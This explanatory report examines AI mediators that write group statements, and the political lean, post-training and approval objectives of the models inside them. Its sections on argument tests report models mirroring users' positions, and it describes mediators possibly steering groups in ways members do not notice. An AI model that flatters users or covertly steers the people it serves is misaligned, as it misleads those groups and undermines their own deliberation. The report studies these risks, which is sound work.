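# Political slant and training objectives in AI mediators: do they steer the groups they serve?

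## How a language model turns many opinions into one statement

An AI mediator is a computer system that takes in a group's opinions and writes a text meant to express what the group shares. Researchers at Google DeepMind built an early one in 2022, and by 2026 public bodies in Britain and California were using related tools to process what residents tell them. These tools are appealing because citizens' assemblies, in which a small group of randomly selected people discusses a public issue, are slow and expensive, and a large consultation can occupy officials for months. A language model can process the same material in hours.

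Whoever writes up a discussion has some power over what the group appears to have concluded. Human mediators and civil servants have always had this power, but a single language model may write for thousands of groups. The model may also have a political lean, meaning a tendency, as measured by a stated test, to favour one side of contested issues. Its developer has trained it toward certain values, and often toward winning approval. It is an open question whether any of this moves groups toward positions that their members' own views and reasons would not have led them to.

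### The models inside a mediator

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it is good at guessing which word comes next. The result is a base model, which Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) call a "next-word prediction machine" in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*. A base model given a question may answer it or may continue with more questions, since both are plausible text.

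Post-training follows a model's initial training and shapes its style, values and limits. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have gone through it. Developers often use a reward model in post-training, which is a separate model that predicts how much a person would like or approve of a given text. They can then score any number of drafts without asking people.

### Inside the Habermas Machine

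The Habermas Machine is the mediator whose workings are easiest to follow in detail. A Google DeepMind team named it after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, October 2024) describes the system and the team's experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The team calls it a "caucus mediator", after the practice of meeting each party privately before proposing terms to all of them.

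A session starts when a group of about five people gets a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member has five minutes to write a short paragraph, 65 words on average, giving a position and usually a reason for it. Members do not read one another's paragraphs, so they learn about the rest of the group only through the mediator's text.

The paragraphs go to a generative model with 70 billion parameters, which writes sixteen candidate statements, each a draft of the group statement that the mediator will offer as the group's common position. A much smaller reward model then takes one member's opinion at a time and predicts how that member would rank the drafts. The system uses these predicted rankings as ballots in a simulated election. Its aggregation rule, the procedure that turns the rankings into one winner, is the Schulze method, a form of ranked-choice voting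 in which near-identical drafts do not split the vote.

In the experiments, the system ran this procedure several times before any human voted, so members received several statements, each the winner of its own simulated election. Members rated and ranked these, and a real election under the same rule chose the group's initial statement. Each member then wrote a private critique of it. The system used the critiques, the original opinions and the initial statement in a new cycle of drafting, prediction and voting that produced a revised statement. Finally, members chose between the initial and revised statements. The process took about fifteen minutes per question.

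The system's stated aim is "to maximize endorsement", where endorsement is a member's rating in answer to the question "do you personally agree with this statement?" Nobody trained the models to change minds, but members rated their positions on each issue before and after the session, and many of those ratings changed.

The drafting step can add ideas that no participant raised. *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes a real session in which a group discussed compulsory voting. The winning initial statement acknowledged that compulsory voting might have benefits but mainly opposed it, and proposed that the government invest in non-coercive ways of raising turnout. No participant had brought up that last idea. By the end, four of the five thought the government should not fine people who don't vote. A good human mediator might well have suggested the same compromise,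 but here it came from the model, and a model could favour one side when it introduces a proposal of its own.

The approach goes back to *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022), by much the same team. Their system also wrote sixteen drafts and predicted how much each person would approve of each one, but it combined approval scores instead of counting ranked ballots. The version they mainly tested chose the draft with the highest average score, and a variant chose the draft with the highest score from its least satisfied reader.

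In one published example, picked at random from the questions that divided people, three participants consider lower speed limits. The first wants lower limits because of pollution, fuel use and road deaths. The second would keep the higher limits but reduce some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, and enforce them better. The third thinks the limits are mainly fine. The model's statement calls current limits appropriate and asks for stricter enforcement near schools and more public education about the effects of driving too fast, including on fuel and pollution. Two of the three participants wanted a lower limit somewhere, but the statement proposes none. Some of the first participant's reasons remain, but as support for public education. One example cannot establish a tendency, but this one shows that a fluent, reasonable-looking compromise can leave out a position.

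Bakker and colleagues wrote that their model was "not trained to adopt a particular opinion". They also warned that its statements might unduly reflect the views of the people they had sampled, or biases from the model's original training.

### Summaries and live facilitators

A simpler approach is for an official to give a general chatbot the responses to a consultation and ask it to summarize them. The chatbot does not predict what each respondent would accept or hold an election, and respondents usually cannot criticize the draft before a decision-maker reads it. Slant could therefore enter at fewer steps, but there are also fewer steps at which someone might catch it.

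The British government has a similar, purpose-built tool called Consult, which groups free-text responses into themes and lets officials explore them on a dashboard. Horton (2025), in *Government-built AI ‘Consult’ Saves Thousands of Staff Days*, reports that officials used it on more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector, and that the review informed the decision to abolish the regulator Ofwat. Consult could be used widely, since there are around 500 public consultations a year, according to the government's page *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.

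In 2026, California used its Engaged California platform to ask residents how AI was affecting their work. According to Government Technology's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement*, staff use a language model to ask plain-language questions about the comments, and AI helps categorize and synthesize them for a public report. The state also releases the raw data, so outsiders can compare the report with the comments. Weinberg (2026), in *California Sees Ways AI Can Support Policymaking*, argues that people need to know the models are "elevating human concerns in human words, not generating their own".

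A facilitator takes part in a live discussion by summarizing, asking questions or prompting people, and it need not write a group statement. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) put language models into five-minute text chats in which three people discussed how to divide a donation among charities. In that setting, a model can influence the group only through the conversation, for instance by choosing which remark to repeat.

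Some real projects mix these functions. Between September 2025 and March 2026, Camden Council in London held an online conversation about adult social care. More than 1,200 residents took part in the opening phase. *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, by Demos, the think tank that led the trial, describes how software nudged silent participants in discussions that had no human facilitator. The council's own report, *Who Cares?* (2026), is less positive about the technology. Staff still had to do some of the facilitating and check the AI analysis by hand. Another platform in the trial offered to predict how residents would vote on answers they had not seen, much as the Habermas Machine predicts rankings. The council did not use those predictions because the provider had not resolved technical queries.

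Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, sort the field by whether AI discovers consensus or generates it. On platforms such as Pol.is, which discover it, people write short statements and vote on each other's, and software finds the ones that unexpected combinations of people support. The Habermas Machine generates consensus, which Enríquez and colleagues consider riskier because the machine's words may replace the group's own deliberation.

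### Convergence, drift and steering

Slant is a one-directional difference between the text the model wrote and the human texts that went into it. Convergence and directional drift describe people rather than texts. Convergence is a fall in disagreement within a group, whichever way opinions move. Directional drift is a change of opinion in the same direction across many people or groups.

In an invented example, five people, A to E, discuss whether the UK should make it easier for asylum seekers to enter. Each rates the proposal from 1 (strongly disagree) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (strongly agree). The table shows their starting positions and three possible outcomes. The last column gives the index of group agreement that Tessler and colleagues used, which is the gap between the share of members who agree and the share who disagree, regardless of how strongly they hold their views.

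| | A | B | C | D | E | Average | Highest minus lowest | Agreement index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| Convergence without drift | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0% |
| Drift without convergence | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 40% |
| Both | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 80% |

When the group converges without drifting, its members end up closer together and the average stays at neutral, but the agreement index stays at zero. When it drifts without converging, everyone moves one step toward easier entry and they remain as far apart as before, yet the index rises to 40 percent because the shift carries members across the neutral line. A rise in this index is therefore weak evidence of convergence unless someone also checks direction. Elsewhere in their paper, Tessler and colleagues do distinguish convergence from a common movement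 toward the majority view, which they call "parallel belief updating".

Steering is directional drift caused by the mediator rather than by the members' own views and reasons. Suppose E wrote about a friend who waited years for an asylum decision, the group statement relayed the point faithfully, and everyone softened a little. Members influencing each other in this way is a normal part of deliberation. Now suppose A and B had both worried about housing, but the statement left it out, and the other three never learned that anyone had raised it. The ratings in the table could be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires comparing what members put into the mediator with what came out.

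Something similar happened when Tessler and colleagues ran a virtual citizens' assembly, where support for easier entry rose from 39 to 51 percent. They tested whether bias in the model's statements could explain such shifts and found no evidence that it did.

### Three suspects

The model's political lean could first affect drafting, when the model decides which arguments to include, how to word them and what compromise to propose. It could also act through the reward model, which began as a language model too and might predict one side's preferences better than the other's. In a consultation summary, the lean would affect which themes the model chooses and how it names them, and in a live chat it would affect which contributions the facilitator picks up. How far current models lean is hard to measure because the result depends on the test. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*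 (2026) found a leftward pattern on a Swiss political questionnaire but a centrist one on 48 actual referendum questions.

The developer's post-training can create a political lean or remove one. It can also have effects that a left–right test may not pick up, such as teaching a model to soften harsh opinions or avoid certain subjects. Like the lean, post-training affects the group mainly through the draft, and its effect depends on how the tool is designed. Both parts of the Habermas Machine were built directly from base models, as the LessWrong explainer notes, so they skipped the general training that turns a model into a polite assistant. Their values came mainly from which participants the team recruited and which statements those participants rated highly. Tessler and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that one could also build such a machine from ordinary chatbots. That version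 would inherit everything the chatbots' developers had trained into them.

The approval objective affects which draft is selected. Eight of the sixteen drafts on asylum policy could tilt each way, and the simulated election would still repeatedly favour one side if its drafts happened to be vaguer or kinder to the majority and people approved more readily of such texts. A chatbot summary involves no election, but user ratings have often already shaped the chatbot. Enríquez and colleagues argue more broadly that any system designed to maximize user satisfaction will undermine deliberation, since people may prefer validation to being challenged.

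Critiques offer some protection against all three, because members can object to a distorted statement. But they can only object to statements they see, and for each one they see, an election with no human voters has already eliminated fifteen other drafts.

Steering is hidden when nobody discloses it or nobody notices it, even if nobody intended it. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments knew that an algorithm wrote the statements, but they could not see the rejected drafts or the statements that other groups received. A slant that repeats across hundreds of groups may not be noticeable to the members of any one group.

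Even a crude intervention can be hard for group members to notice. In the 2022 experiments, Bakker and colleagues silently left some members' opinions out of the model's input. The excluded members' agreement was about half a point lower on average on a seven-point scale, but they rated the quality of the writing about as highly as everyone else did. A sense of fair treatment is not much of a safeguard either. In the charity discussions, Parisi and colleagues found that participants reported greater trust in the process under the same conditions in which the facilitator had shifted where the money went.

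## What political lean current models show, and why the tests disagree

Most researchers who measure a model's political lean give it a questionnaire written for humans. They ask, for example, whether it agrees that the rich should pay more tax, and compare its answers with those of politicians or voters. Others have the model vote on real proposals, write essays and speeches, or argue with a simulated user. Chatbots usually come out left of centre on questionnaires. Results on the other tests vary, and the same model can look progressive on one test and cautious on another.

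### What each kind of test can miss

Questionnaires are simple to run and make it easy to compare models with people, but they force a chatbot to pick an option even when it would tell an ordinary user it has no opinion. The researcher then records that pick as a preference.

A model's measured lean also depends on the group it is compared with. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had 43 models answer the same survey questions as American voters, vote on the same bills as members of Congress and decide the same cases as Supreme Court justices. On the voter survey, every model fell on the Democratic side, and some were well to the left of the average strong Democrat. On the congressional votes, the models were spread across the gap between the parties on the main left–right dimension. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models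 when it voted as a legislator and among the most liberal when it answered as a voter, while Phi 3.5 MoE showed the opposite pattern. A model's average can also hide differences between issues. Mistral Large took liberal positions on healthcare, immigration and abortion, but a strongly conservative one on policing.

Votes on concrete proposals are closer to real political decisions, since a bill has costs and details that a principle lacks. But a one-word vote doesn't show how the model would frame the issue, and the result of the real vote may be in the model's training data. Free writing is closer to what a mediator does. Its weakness is that researchers have to classify thousands of texts, usually with another language model.

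Argument over several turns tests whether a model keeps its position. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, had a simulated user discuss 38 topics with 13 models in Brazilian Portuguese, sometimes taking one side and sometimes the other. The median model ended up mirroring the user on 50 percent of topics when the user asked for its opinion, and on 79 percent when the user argued without asking. Llama 4 Maverick went from 34 to 95 percent, although Kimi K2 fell from 32 to 24. Many of the positions that a questionnaire records would probably change if a user kept arguing against them. A mediator, though, receives opinions from several people who disagree, and this test does not show which of them it would follow.

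### The Swiss questionnaire and the Swiss ballot

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* compares a questionnaire with votes, both from Switzerland. The questionnaire came from Smartvote, a website that matches Swiss voters with candidates. The study put its 75 questions to the models in German and compared the answers of 66 of the models with those of 184 elected members of the National Council, the lower house of parliament. All 66 were in a narrow area to the left of the parliament's centre. They generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party.

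Nine leading models then voted on 48 Swiss federal referendums from March 2021 to March 2026. Each model received text from the official voter booklet in German, French, Italian and Romansh, and at three lengths. The shortest was a summary, and the longest included the arguments for and against. The main results use the German summaries. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98 percent of these summaries, which left eight models.

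The study describes each model's pattern with a rank correlation between a party's place from left to right and the model's agreement with that party. A value of −1 means agreement falls steadily from left to right, and +1 means it rises steadily. The eight models averaged −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referendums. On the referendums, most models agreed most with Die Mitte, a centrist party, or the centre-right FDP, so the positive average does not mean they had become right-wing. No single model's referendum correlation was statistically significant, but the correlation rose for all eight between the questionnaire and the referendums. Agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 percentage points and agreement with the FDP by only 6. Some of that drop comes from switching from a four-point scale to a plain yes or no.

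A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which side it favoured in the referendums (correlation −0.25, p = 0.55). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with eight models the true correlation could be anything from strongly negative to moderately positive. The models' questionnaire positions were also so similar that there was little variation to predict from. The shift of the whole group toward the centre is better supported.

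The study's preferred explanation is that left-wing parties more often recommend a vote for change. A model that becomes more inclined to vote No when given a specific bill will then agree with those parties less often, even if it has not moved to the right. This explanation fits Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large well. Grok voted No on 94 percent of the referendums and Mistral on 83 percent, and neither rejected one side's proposals significantly more often than the other's. Grok, for example, rejected 91 percent of the progressive proposals and 94 percent of the conservative ones. The explanation is less convincing for the other six models, which voted Yes on between 45 and 65 percent of the referendums.

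Some models may also have memorized the referendum results. GPT-5.4 matched the popular result on 98 percent of the referendums. A model that repeated the results from memory would agree most with the parties that usually win, and it could look centrist for that reason alone. However, the study found no significant drop in accuracy on referendums held after a model's release, though for two of the models it had only eight such votes.

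Language made a large difference for some models and almost none for others:

| Model | Yes, German | Yes, French | Yes, Italian | Yes, Romansh | Same answer in every language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% | 94% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% | 83% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% | 50% |

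Mistral refused 42 percent of the Romansh questions, so its 82 percent is based on only about 28 answers. Even so, a Swiss AI mediator running on Mistral or Llama might treat the same proposal differently depending on the language its users write in.

Models do not always take centrist positions on concrete proposals. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, had models vote on more than 15,000 motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. The votes placed the models at the centre-left or centre, far from the conservative right. Most of the models were small or old, such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which may explain the difference from the Swiss result. Another possible reason is that the models saw only each motion's demands, and a motion can demand something of the government without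 setting out the trade-offs.

### Writing about the Swedish election

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, tested six models on writing tasks before Sweden's September 2026 election. They combined 107 policy proposals, mostly from websites that match voters with parties, with 77 tasks, such as writing a speech, a press release or a social media post. They worded each request in neutral, positive and negative versions, which made 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 responses across the six. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each response on a five-step scale from fully supporting the proposal to fully opposing it. The team has not yet finished checking those classifications against human coders.

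Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), names Grok as the exception. In the paper itself, the Social Democrats were numerically the closest party to all six models, Grok included, but the gaps between parties were too small to be statistically reliable.

This is weaker evidence of moderation than it sounds. On each proposal, the researchers scored the models from −2 to +2, but the parties only at −2, −1, +1 or +2. A model that wrote perfectly balanced text would therefore be one or two points from every party on every proposal. A model that supported every proposal could also end up near the middle, because left-wing and right-wing proposals would offset each other.

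Something like the second case happened. In response to neutral requests, no model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals. On average, the five models other than Grok wrote in favour of both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), although these proposals go in opposite political directions. The wording of the requests may partly explain this, since the paper's example of a neutral request, "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", leaves little room for opposition.

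Grok's difference is harder to attribute to wording, because it took the conservative side whether that meant writing for a proposal or against one. It opposed the third gender (−0.46) and strongly supported the repeal (+1.92). It also supported making health and education staff report undocumented migrants (+1.22), while the other five models averaged close to zero. GPT differed from the others by writing mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 issues.

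### Yes on one test, No on another

An older study, *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025), asked models to choose between two positions on American controversies from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website. The five models tested on the full set favoured the "pro" side on 58 to 79 percent of issues.

This may not conflict with the caution that Grok and Mistral showed in the Swiss referendums, because "pro" on that website does not always mean change. The "pro" side of the question about the American penny wants to keep it in circulation, and other questions, such as whether golf is a sport, involve no policy. The models also differed. Triedman and Shmatikov did not test Mistral, and they tested an earlier version of Grok only on the ten issues that most divided the other models.

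The Swedish study can be compared more closely with the Swiss one because both used the same version of Mistral Large. The model voted No on 83 percent of the Swiss referendums. In the Swedish study, most of its texts were wholly supportive on 31 proposals, and most were opposed on none. The proposals were different, but the task probably matters more. Asking a model to write about a proposal encourages it to argue in favor, while a yes-or-no vote leaves more room for caution. Since a mediator's task is to write, the Swedish result may be the better guide to its drafts.

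*MILLSTONE* also found that arguments easily moved the models, which is the more important finding for mediators. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It favoured removal every time when given only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97 percent of the time when given only arguments against. Claude Opus 4 declined to take a position on gun control in 83 percent of trials, but it stopped declining once the prompt included any arguments, even balanced ones.

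In the Swiss study, longer texts with arguments changed few votes. But the official booklet covers both sides, while the opinions that reach a mediator may be lopsided. *MILLSTONE* suggests that if four of five members argue for the same thing, the model will tend to follow them whatever its usual position.

### Models from the second half of 2026

In October 2026, Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 American races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that GPT chose the Democrat in 97 percent of the answers that named a major-party candidate, and Grok chose the Republican in 92 percent. Those percentages exclude refusals, which made up 22 percent of GPT's answers and 26 percent of Grok's. Local politics had limited influence. *Grok, GPT Midterm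 Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts.

The models could search the web in that test. When Convovo turned search off and listed the candidates by name and party, Grok refused all three attempts in 441 of the 479 races. Both conditions changed at once, so it is unclear which one caused the refusals.

OpenAI replied that the test used its developer interface, and that ChatGPT declines to tell people how to vote. That is a reasonable defence of ChatGPT but less reassuring about mediators, because developers often build their products on such an interface. The refusals may also be easy to get around, since Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, reports that Parikh got the consumer apps to make largely the same picks with simple prompts. Still, nobody asks a mediator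 to choose a candidate, and a forced choice turns even a slight preference into a lopsided total.

In ordinary use the effects look much smaller. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked questions about the midterms in their own ChatGPT accounts, with the memory feature on and off. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. With memory on, however, the answers moved about a tenth of a standard deviation toward the user's party. In this preliminary analysis, the difference seemed to lie in what the answers emphasized. Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) reports that chatbots in Spain also mostly avoided endorsements, with Grok and ChatGPT the most likely to express a preference. A mediator is more likely to show slant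 through emphasis than through endorsements, so counting endorsements would miss it.

### The dispute over the word "bias"

Aldahoul and colleagues object to the term "political bias". In statistics, bias is the gap between an estimate and the truth, so political bias would be the gap between a model and neutrality. But nobody has defined neutrality in a way that all sides accept. The political centre in Sweden differs from that in the United States, so the same answers could make a model moderate in one country and left-wing in the other. Aldahoul and colleagues prefer the term "ideology", meaning the pattern of positions a model expresses.

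Much of the evidence is unaffected by this objection because it compares models or tests with each other, which doesn't require locating the political centre. GPT and Grok chose opposite parties in the same races, and eight models shifted between a questionnaire and a ballot.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses paired requests to test whether a model treats opposing viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality. Fortune (2025) gives the scores for even-handedness as 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. The scores depend partly on the grader, which is itself a language model. Llama 4's score differed most when Anthropic used GPT-5 as the grader instead of Claude, according to its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which uses Anthropic's grading rubric,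 finds that models' neutrality also shifts with the language of the prompt. In the *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026), that model's developer reports no reliable difference in quality between sides across 556 sets of matched English prompts, but finds that the model's behaviour varied by language.

Grok's high score for even-handedness is compatible with its results in Sweden, where a later version also argued for or against a proposal on request more than 90 percent of the time in each direction. A model can argue both sides equally well when told which one to take, and still favour one without that instruction. Mediators usually aren't told to take a side, so a paired test can fail to measure the behaviour that matters most for them.

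Comparisons between models are also limited, because they cannot reveal a lean that all the models share. On the Swiss questionnaire, leading models agreed with one another more than politicians from the same party did. A mediator's slant can be measured against the opinions its group submitted, which are a better reference point because nobody has to decide where the political centre lies.

### From a lean score to a mediator

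Lean scores can show where to look for problems. The Swedish study, for example, is good reason for anyone planning to use Grok to mediate a discussion of migration to check its drafts closely. The scores also suggest that replacing one model with another could change what a mediator writes, even if the rest of the system stays the same.

Tests of political lean cannot show the direction or size of the slant in a particular group statement. Most test a model without giving it any group's opinions, and arguments in the prompt can overturn its usual answer. The score may also come from a different language or model version than the mediator uses, or from a consumer app when the mediator uses the developer interface. Scores for finished chatbots are of little use for a system like the Habermas Machine, whose developers started from base models.

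A mediator that shared the habit of voting No would favour leaving things as they are, so left and right may not be the relevant directions for describing its slant. Its group statements would seem to lean right when progressives in the group wanted a new law and left when conservatives wanted to repeal an old one. Averaged over many groups, its left–right score could be close to zero.

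## How post-training, safety rules and developer instructions can tilt a draft

A developer can change what a model writes about immigration without giving it a political goal. The examples and rules that make a chatbot polite and safe also teach it which claims to state firmly and which to soften or leave out. A sentence in a product's instructions can have a similar effect without further training.

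### How training changes an answer

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects thousands of requests, each with a good answer, and adjusts the model until it gives those answers a high probability. The model learns the content of the examples as well as their style. If most of the examples about immigration are sympathetic to migrants, or decline to take a side, the model will tend to treat new questions about immigration the same way, even if the people who wrote the examples only wanted to teach it to be helpful.

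In the next stage, preference training, people or another model compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. In the older method, the developer trains a reward model on these choices, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and directly trains the language model to make the preferred answers more likely than the rejected ones.

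Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for the ideal result of the older method:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

Here β sets how much the reward counts. A model might start out equally likely to write a draft welcoming more immigration and a draft opposing it. If the reward model scores the welcoming draft one point higher and β is 1, that draft becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other and appears 73 percent of the time. With a gap of two points, it would appear 88 percent of the time. A modest but consistent preference among raters can therefore greatly change what the model writes.

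A developer can also write down its principles. In constitutional AI, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) explains, the model learns to critique and revise its own answers against a charter. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish such documents for their models. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a comparison in which a single principle, roughly to do what is good for humanity, worked fairly well, but specific principles gave the developer more control over particular values. For example, a rule against demeaning language would probably affect a draft about immigration more directly than a general instruction to be good.

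### Does the lean come from post-training?

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbots and five base models. Most of the tests placed the chatbots left of centre and the base models close to the centre, which suggested that post-training had created the lean. But the base models' scores were similar to those from random answers. About 42 percent of the base models' responses were invalid, and Rozado's reading of a sample agreed with the automated scoring only 56 percent of the time. Rozado therefore called the base-model result inconclusive. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a clearer result, as the model moved left after training on left-leaning material and right after training on right-leaning material.

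Aldahoul and colleagues have since repeated the comparison with newer models, putting American survey questions to the base and post-trained versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They dropped a fourth model because its base version chose whichever option came first. The remaining base versions were mostly near the centre, and all three models moved left after post-training, to roughly where strong Democrats stand. Their positions also became more consistent across issues. The researchers conclude that post-training either introduces the lean or substantially amplifies it.

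Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found signs that political slant begins before post-training. They studied OLMo 3, an open model whose developer releases its training data. The base version already leaned the same way as the later versions, though more weakly. The table shows what they found in samples of the data. The last column shows how closely positions in the data matched the model's own on eight policy issues, where 1 would be a perfect match.

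| Training stage of OLMo 3 | Texts with a political lean | Left-leaning texts per right-leaning text | Correlation with the model's positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, main stage | 6.0% | 1.8 | 0.92 |
| Base model, final stage | 4.9% | 1.7 | 0.91 |
| Example answers | 2.6% | 6.3 | 0.96 |
| Preference training | 2.3% | 4.5 | 0.93 |

The data and the model lean the same way politically, but the correlations cannot show that one caused the other. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) found no significant correlation between models' views on Supreme Court cases and their post-training data.

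These results can be reconciled. A base model that answers erratically will average out near the centre even if it has a weak lean. Post-training could reveal that lean by teaching the model to answer questions properly, a possibility Rozado raised in 2024. But the example answers used to post-train OLMo 3 were much more one-sided than its earlier training text, so post-training may well have strengthened the lean too.

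### Rewarding truth and getting a lean

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, examined the reward models used in post-training. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics, and compared the scores reward models gave each side. Three reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences all scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

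The team then removed the small amount of political material from four collections of facts and used them to train new reward models, in three sizes, only to prefer true statements to false ones. Even so, 11 of the 12 combinations favoured left-leaning statements. The tilt was strongest on topics such as climate, energy and labour unions, and weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. False statements and right-leaning ones may have shared a stylistic habit, such as using more negatives, but a check with a much simpler model supported that explanation for only one of the four collections. The team could not identify the cause.

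Later work suggests that the base model may be part of the answer. Christian and colleagues compared which one-word answers ten leading reward models scored highest for questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama favoured words about freedom and success more than those built on Google's Gemma, which favoured words about love and friendship. The difference persisted when the team trained its own reward models on identical preference data.

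Fulay and colleagues built their truthfulness models on Pythia, which was trained on a text collection called the Pile. Ceron and colleagues found about 2.5 left-leaning documents in the Pile for every right-leaning one, so the lean could have been in Pythia from the start. This explanation is tentative because Pythia's answers on policy were less consistent than those of the other models Ceron's group tested.

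The Habermas Machine's developers started from base models, so no chatbot's reward model shaped its drafts. The mediator's own reward model could still have inherited a political slant from the base model it was built on.

### What training experiments can show

To test cause and effect, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained the same base models on different data and tracked their answers to 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration. WildChat, a set of example answers from real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised a small Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, left the neutral share almost unchanged and raised the supportive share by 15 points.

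The team then applied preference training and concluded that it rarely changes the stances a model has already learned from example answers. The preferred and rejected answers in standard data usually express similar values, so choosing between them teaches the model little about politics. The results varied more than this conclusion implies, however, and one method raised support by 18 points on immigration and 27 on climate change. When the team built a dataset in which the two answers clearly differed in values, preference training changed the model's stances.

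Training a model on one subject can also affect how it writes about others. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 answers to economics questions. The answers were factually defensible and passed OpenAI's moderation checks, but they consistently took either a right-wing or a left-wing approach. Each version of the model moved in the corresponding direction on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. Putting five of the examples in the prompt instead had a similar but weaker effect. A council that fine-tuned a mediator on its own economic reports might therefore change how the mediator writes about policing.

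*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) comes closer to mediation because it measures whose positions a model takes up. Both the original Qwen3-8B and a version further trained on political text from Wikipedia were more receptive to left-wing users. Further training on text from Grokipedia, xAI's encyclopedia, reversed the pattern. A developer's choice of training text could therefore affect which group members' positions a mediator takes up most.

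### Are base models a neutral alternative?

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, suggest that a base model might be neutral enough to supply candidate statements, citing Rozado's finding that base models seem more moderate. But Rozado noted that the base models' central scores seemed to come from views on both sides cancelling out, so an individual draft could still lean to one side.

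In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared how Llama 3.1 8B completed 84 unfinished sentences before and after post-training. The base model completed a sentence about Medicare for All by calling it a disaster, and one about abortion access by calling it a right. The post-trained model responded to the political prompts with neutral descriptions or arguments from several sides. Tam argues that this tendency helps explain why forced-choice questionnaires find a political lean that may not appear in open-ended writing.

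A base model could therefore write strongly partisan drafts whose direction depends on small features of the prompt. A mediator that chooses among sixteen drafts might cope with this if the drafts lean in both directions, but one that generates a single draft would be more exposed. Tam also found that post-training leaves the model's internal representation of partisanship largely in place, and warns that a user's political identity could bring the partisan writing back. In a mediator, the members' opinions might have the same effect.

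### Five safety norms and what they could remove

Post-training teaches some habits that have no political purpose but could still remove political content from a draft. The examples in this part are invented.

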